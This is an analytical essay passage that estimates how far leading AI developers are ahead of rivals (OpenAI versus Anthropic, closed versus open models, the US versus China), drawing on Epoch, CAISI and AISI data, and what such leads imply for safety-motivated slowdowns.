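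So GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months and nine points behind. The 3.4-month lag does not predict how long Z.ai will need to gain those nine points, because Z.ai may improve more slowly than the leading companies did.

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is easy to misread when it is given as a percentage. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives 2.7%, based on scores from Arena, where people compare answers from two AIs and choose the one they prefer. In March 2026, the leading American model had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese one had 1,464. The zero point of these ratings is arbitrary, and adding 1,000 points to both would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing either model. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point advantage means that people prefer the American model's answer about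 56% of the time.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a different scale in May 2026. It treated models like students and test tasks like exam questions. A model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 tests, then rescaled them so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI put the lag at about eight months. Only this last figure can be compared directly with the lead MIRI wanted, because both are measured in time.

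Most of the estimates below use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from more than 50 tests. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

### Between the leading companies

GPT-4 held the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

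Companies have held the lead for longer than models have, because OpenAI's new models often overtook its own earlier ones. In Epoch's dated scores, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times over the same period. OpenAI had three unbroken spells in the lead, each lasting between 180 and 216 days. But a company can lead for six months with a rival a few weeks behind, so the time a rival took to match each score is a better guide to how far ahead the leader was. The table shows how long Anthropic took to match the scores of some of OpenAI's leading models, calculated from Epoch's data.

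| OpenAI model | Released | Anthropic matched its score after | Anthropic came within one point after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 days | 352 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | 156 days | 69 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | 222 days | 166 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 182 days | 109 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 126 days | 56 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 96 days | 84 days |
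| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 47 days | 47 days |

Anthropic's lag fell from more than seven months to less than seven weeks in about a year, and in June 2026 its Claude Fable 5 took the lead. However, the exact lags are sensitive to small differences in scores. Claude Opus 4.5 missed GPT-5's score by 0.03 points, which adds 73 days to Anthropic's lag on the strict measure. Epoch's uncertainty about a single score is usually several points, and Epoch revises old scores slightly when it adds new tests.

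The other large American companies were further back. By mid-August 2026, their best models in Epoch's data lagged about as far behind as the best Chinese ones.

| Company | Best model | Score | Time since a leading model first scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.3 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 4.9 months |
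| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.2 months |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5.9 months |

These lags are measured to each model's release date. Differences of about a month mean little, because the likely range for Kimi K3's score alone covers about four months of progress. The scores also leave out Google's Gemini 4 models, which were released after Epoch collected the data. Still, the figures suggest that the leading developer in the summer of 2026 had at least one rival a few weeks behind and half a dozen more within about six months.

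### Between closed and open models

Open models matter to the argument because they show how soon an ability becomes available to people no developer can supervise. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for errors in the scores, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag rose to six months when the researchers required the open model's actual score to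 be higher.

The average gap was eight points, or nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's current pace. The four-month figure is therefore close to the shortest lag consistent with the data.

Open models used to lag further behind, at least in the case of GPT-4. The LessWrong post *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that it took more than a year for an open model, Llama-3-405B, to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a capable open reasoning model only four months later.

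In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models trailed closed models at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer figure is based on results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

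AISI warned that these results did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Later tests suggest that the jump was hard to match. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It could not complete the hardest stages of turning flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models' lag in hacking at six to seven months. A test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture showed a lag of about seven months.

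The lag has not clearly grown or shrunk. AISI's estimate for hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four. The choice of tests makes a larger difference than either change. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot practise on, and finds that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. The post adds that the private results may exaggerate the lag, since testers often run open models through outside companies whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

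### Between the United States and China

Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. Epoch found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so this is largely the same as the gap between open and closed models.

CAISI based its estimate of eight months on tests, some of them private, that it had chosen before seeing the results. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. In December 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, put the lag at six and a half months. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reached the same figure. These two estimates may not be independent, since the think tank used Epoch's index and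 80,000 Hours may have relied on the same scores.

Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months is consistent with them. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows until the next release. If each Chinese model arrives 4.5 months behind and no better Chinese model follows for 4 months, the lag ranges from 4.5 to 8.5 months and averages 6.5.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag to as much as nine months. Even nine months is less than the shortest lead MIRI asked for.

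### What the scores leave out

Release dates do not show when a developer first had a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 18 months before Anthropic released a model that matched it. Anthropic must also have finished its model some time before releasing it. If it waited two months, OpenAI's real lead was about 16 months. By this estimate, OpenAI had the kind of lead MIRI wanted, and spent more than six months of it making GPT-4 safer and more useful without losing first place.

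If OpenAI and Anthropic hold back their best models for longer than their rivals do, public scores understate their lead over everyone else and are a less reliable guide to which of the two is ahead.

Easy tests hide differences too. CAISI's results for the same two models show how much depends on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
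| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score near the maximum on the first two tests, so neither test can show how much better GPT-5.5 is. The last three tests leave more room for improvement and show a large gap. An index that includes many nearly solved tests will make followers look closer to the leader than they are.

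A company that trains its model on a rival's answers may match the rival's test scores from six months earlier without knowing how to make the next advance. It can follow closely for years and still be unable to overtake. If the leader disappeared or stopped releasing models, the follower might slow down sharply. In that case, a six-month lag in test scores could correspond to a much longer lag in reaching AGI.

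AGI may require an idea that today's tests do not measure. A developer that trails on every test might have that idea first, just as DeepSeek, a relatively unknown company, surprised investors in January 2025.

Yudkowsky's comparison also assumes that the careful project and its rival have similar computing power, while 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much as China. The American lead therefore comes from both better methods and far more chips. A lead gained partly through chips is just as useful, because a developer can still use the time for safety work. But it is weak evidence of how far a careful project could get ahead of a rival with similar computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals.

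A follower does not have to match the leader to be dangerous. Epoch's researchers had GLM-5.3, an open model well behind the frontier, study fixes to the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet released to users. For six Firefox releases, it turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. If a certain level of ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the danger depends on when each developer reaches that level, and being far beyond it gives the leader no extra protection.

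### Whether a lead could grow

Estimates of how much distillation shortens a lead are the best evidence that secrecy could lengthen one. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated that America's advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies make up roughly half of this through distillation. If American companies could stop distillation completely, their lead might double.

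That figure comes from a model of what would have happened without copying, and past events give reason to doubt it. OpenAI did not publish its method for training o1-preview, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Researchers can sometimes work out a method once they know it works.

Chip controls have a mixed record. Chinese companies are short of chips and have stayed behind throughout, as the controls' supporters would predict. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not keep up at all without American help. Moonshot has been accused of training Kimi K3 partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand, though Heffernan notes that China's embassy called the claims entirely unfounded. If the accusations are true, stricter enforcement could still slow Chinese developers considerably. But a 16-fold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only about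 half a year.

The Institute for Progress's estimate for a 16-fold advantage in computing power, which is four doublings, implies that each doubling adds roughly three and a quarter months to a lead, if every doubling is worth the same and nobody copies. A two-year lead would then require about 170 times as much computing power as the rival has. Export controls are unlikely to produce such an advantage, and they do not slow xAI, Google or Meta.

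Automated research could widen leads if a company's best private models speed up its own work more than public models speed up everyone else's. It could also make the same lead in months a larger lead in capability. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by about six points a year, so a four-month lead equaled about two points. At today's 14 points a year, it equals almost five. If automation doubled that pace again, the same lead would equal more than nine points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

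Leads have shown little sign of getting longer so far. Anthropic closed in on OpenAI during the same period in which both companies handed much of their programming to AI. The recent lags on hacking are at the long end of AISI's range, which might be an early sign that the gap is widening, but they are based on a few models. A more capable leader also does not necessarily have more time, since automation speeds up the rival's work too.

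### Measured leads against one to two years

If a project has a four-month lead over a rival that is three years from AGI, it can slow down by at most 4/36, or about 11%, without falling behind. Slowing down that much would leave it no time to use its AGI before the rival has one too. The table gives the largest slowdown that each measured lead allows.

| Lead | Rival 1 year from AGI | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
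|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 days (OpenAI over Anthropic, spring 2026) | 13% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| 4 months (closed over open models) | 33% | 17% | 11% | 8% |
| 6.5 months (United States over China) | 54% | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| 352 days (GPT-4) | 96% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Yudkowsky's minimum delay is 50% in every column. Only two of these leads are long enough to absorb that delay, and only when the rival is a year from AGI. In that case, the American lead over China would leave the United States about two weeks to use its AGI before China caught up.

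A careful project has to stay ahead of every rival that might cut corners, so its lead over the closest one is what matters. An American company six months ahead of Chinese developers may be only seven weeks ahead of another American company. It could rely on the six-month lead only if its American rivals were equally careful or the law required them to be.

These figures make the single careful project that Yudkowsky described in 2017 look even less realistic. He expected the abilities of a lethal AGI to reach five other developers within two years. GPT-4 was not a lethal AGI, but its abilities spread faster than that. By Epoch's scores, eight other developers had matched it by the end of 2024, less than 22 months after its release. MIRI can fairly cite this as a reason to prefer a halt, but it is not evidence that a halt is necessary, because that depends on how long alignment takes.

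Christiano's approach needs no lead, so short lags threaten it less. An 11% slowdown would cover the 10% overhead he once thought society could tolerate, if all of it took the form of delay. The lead over the nearest company is too short to cover it, so that company would have to accept the overhead too. Safeguards have not spread as quickly as abilities, which is worrying for his approach. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks, and AISI met little resistance from the other open models it tested. Those developers either did not think even existing safety measures were worthwhile or could not make them last in a model that anyone can modify.

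People who want a responsible leader to use its lead late can point out that a short lead allows a proportionally larger slowdown when AGI is close. If the rival is six months from AGI, a four-month lead lets the leader slow down by 67%. Bostrom's pause of a few months is therefore possible for a leader with a four-month lead, but not for one that is seven weeks ahead. Anthropic's six-week postponement would use up nearly all of a seven-week lead if the rest of its research stopped too.

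A leader may also keep deciding that it is not far enough ahead to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Several wanted a larger lead first, but nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that fear of losing the race makes any lead feel too small, so "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against slowing down.

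Supporters of a general slowdown can use the lags to estimate how long one country could slow down alone. With a lead of 6.5 months, the United States would finish 5.5 to 17.5 months after China if it alone took the extra year or two that Amodei wants. It could slow down for a few months without China's consent, but the American companies that are only weeks apart would still have to agree.
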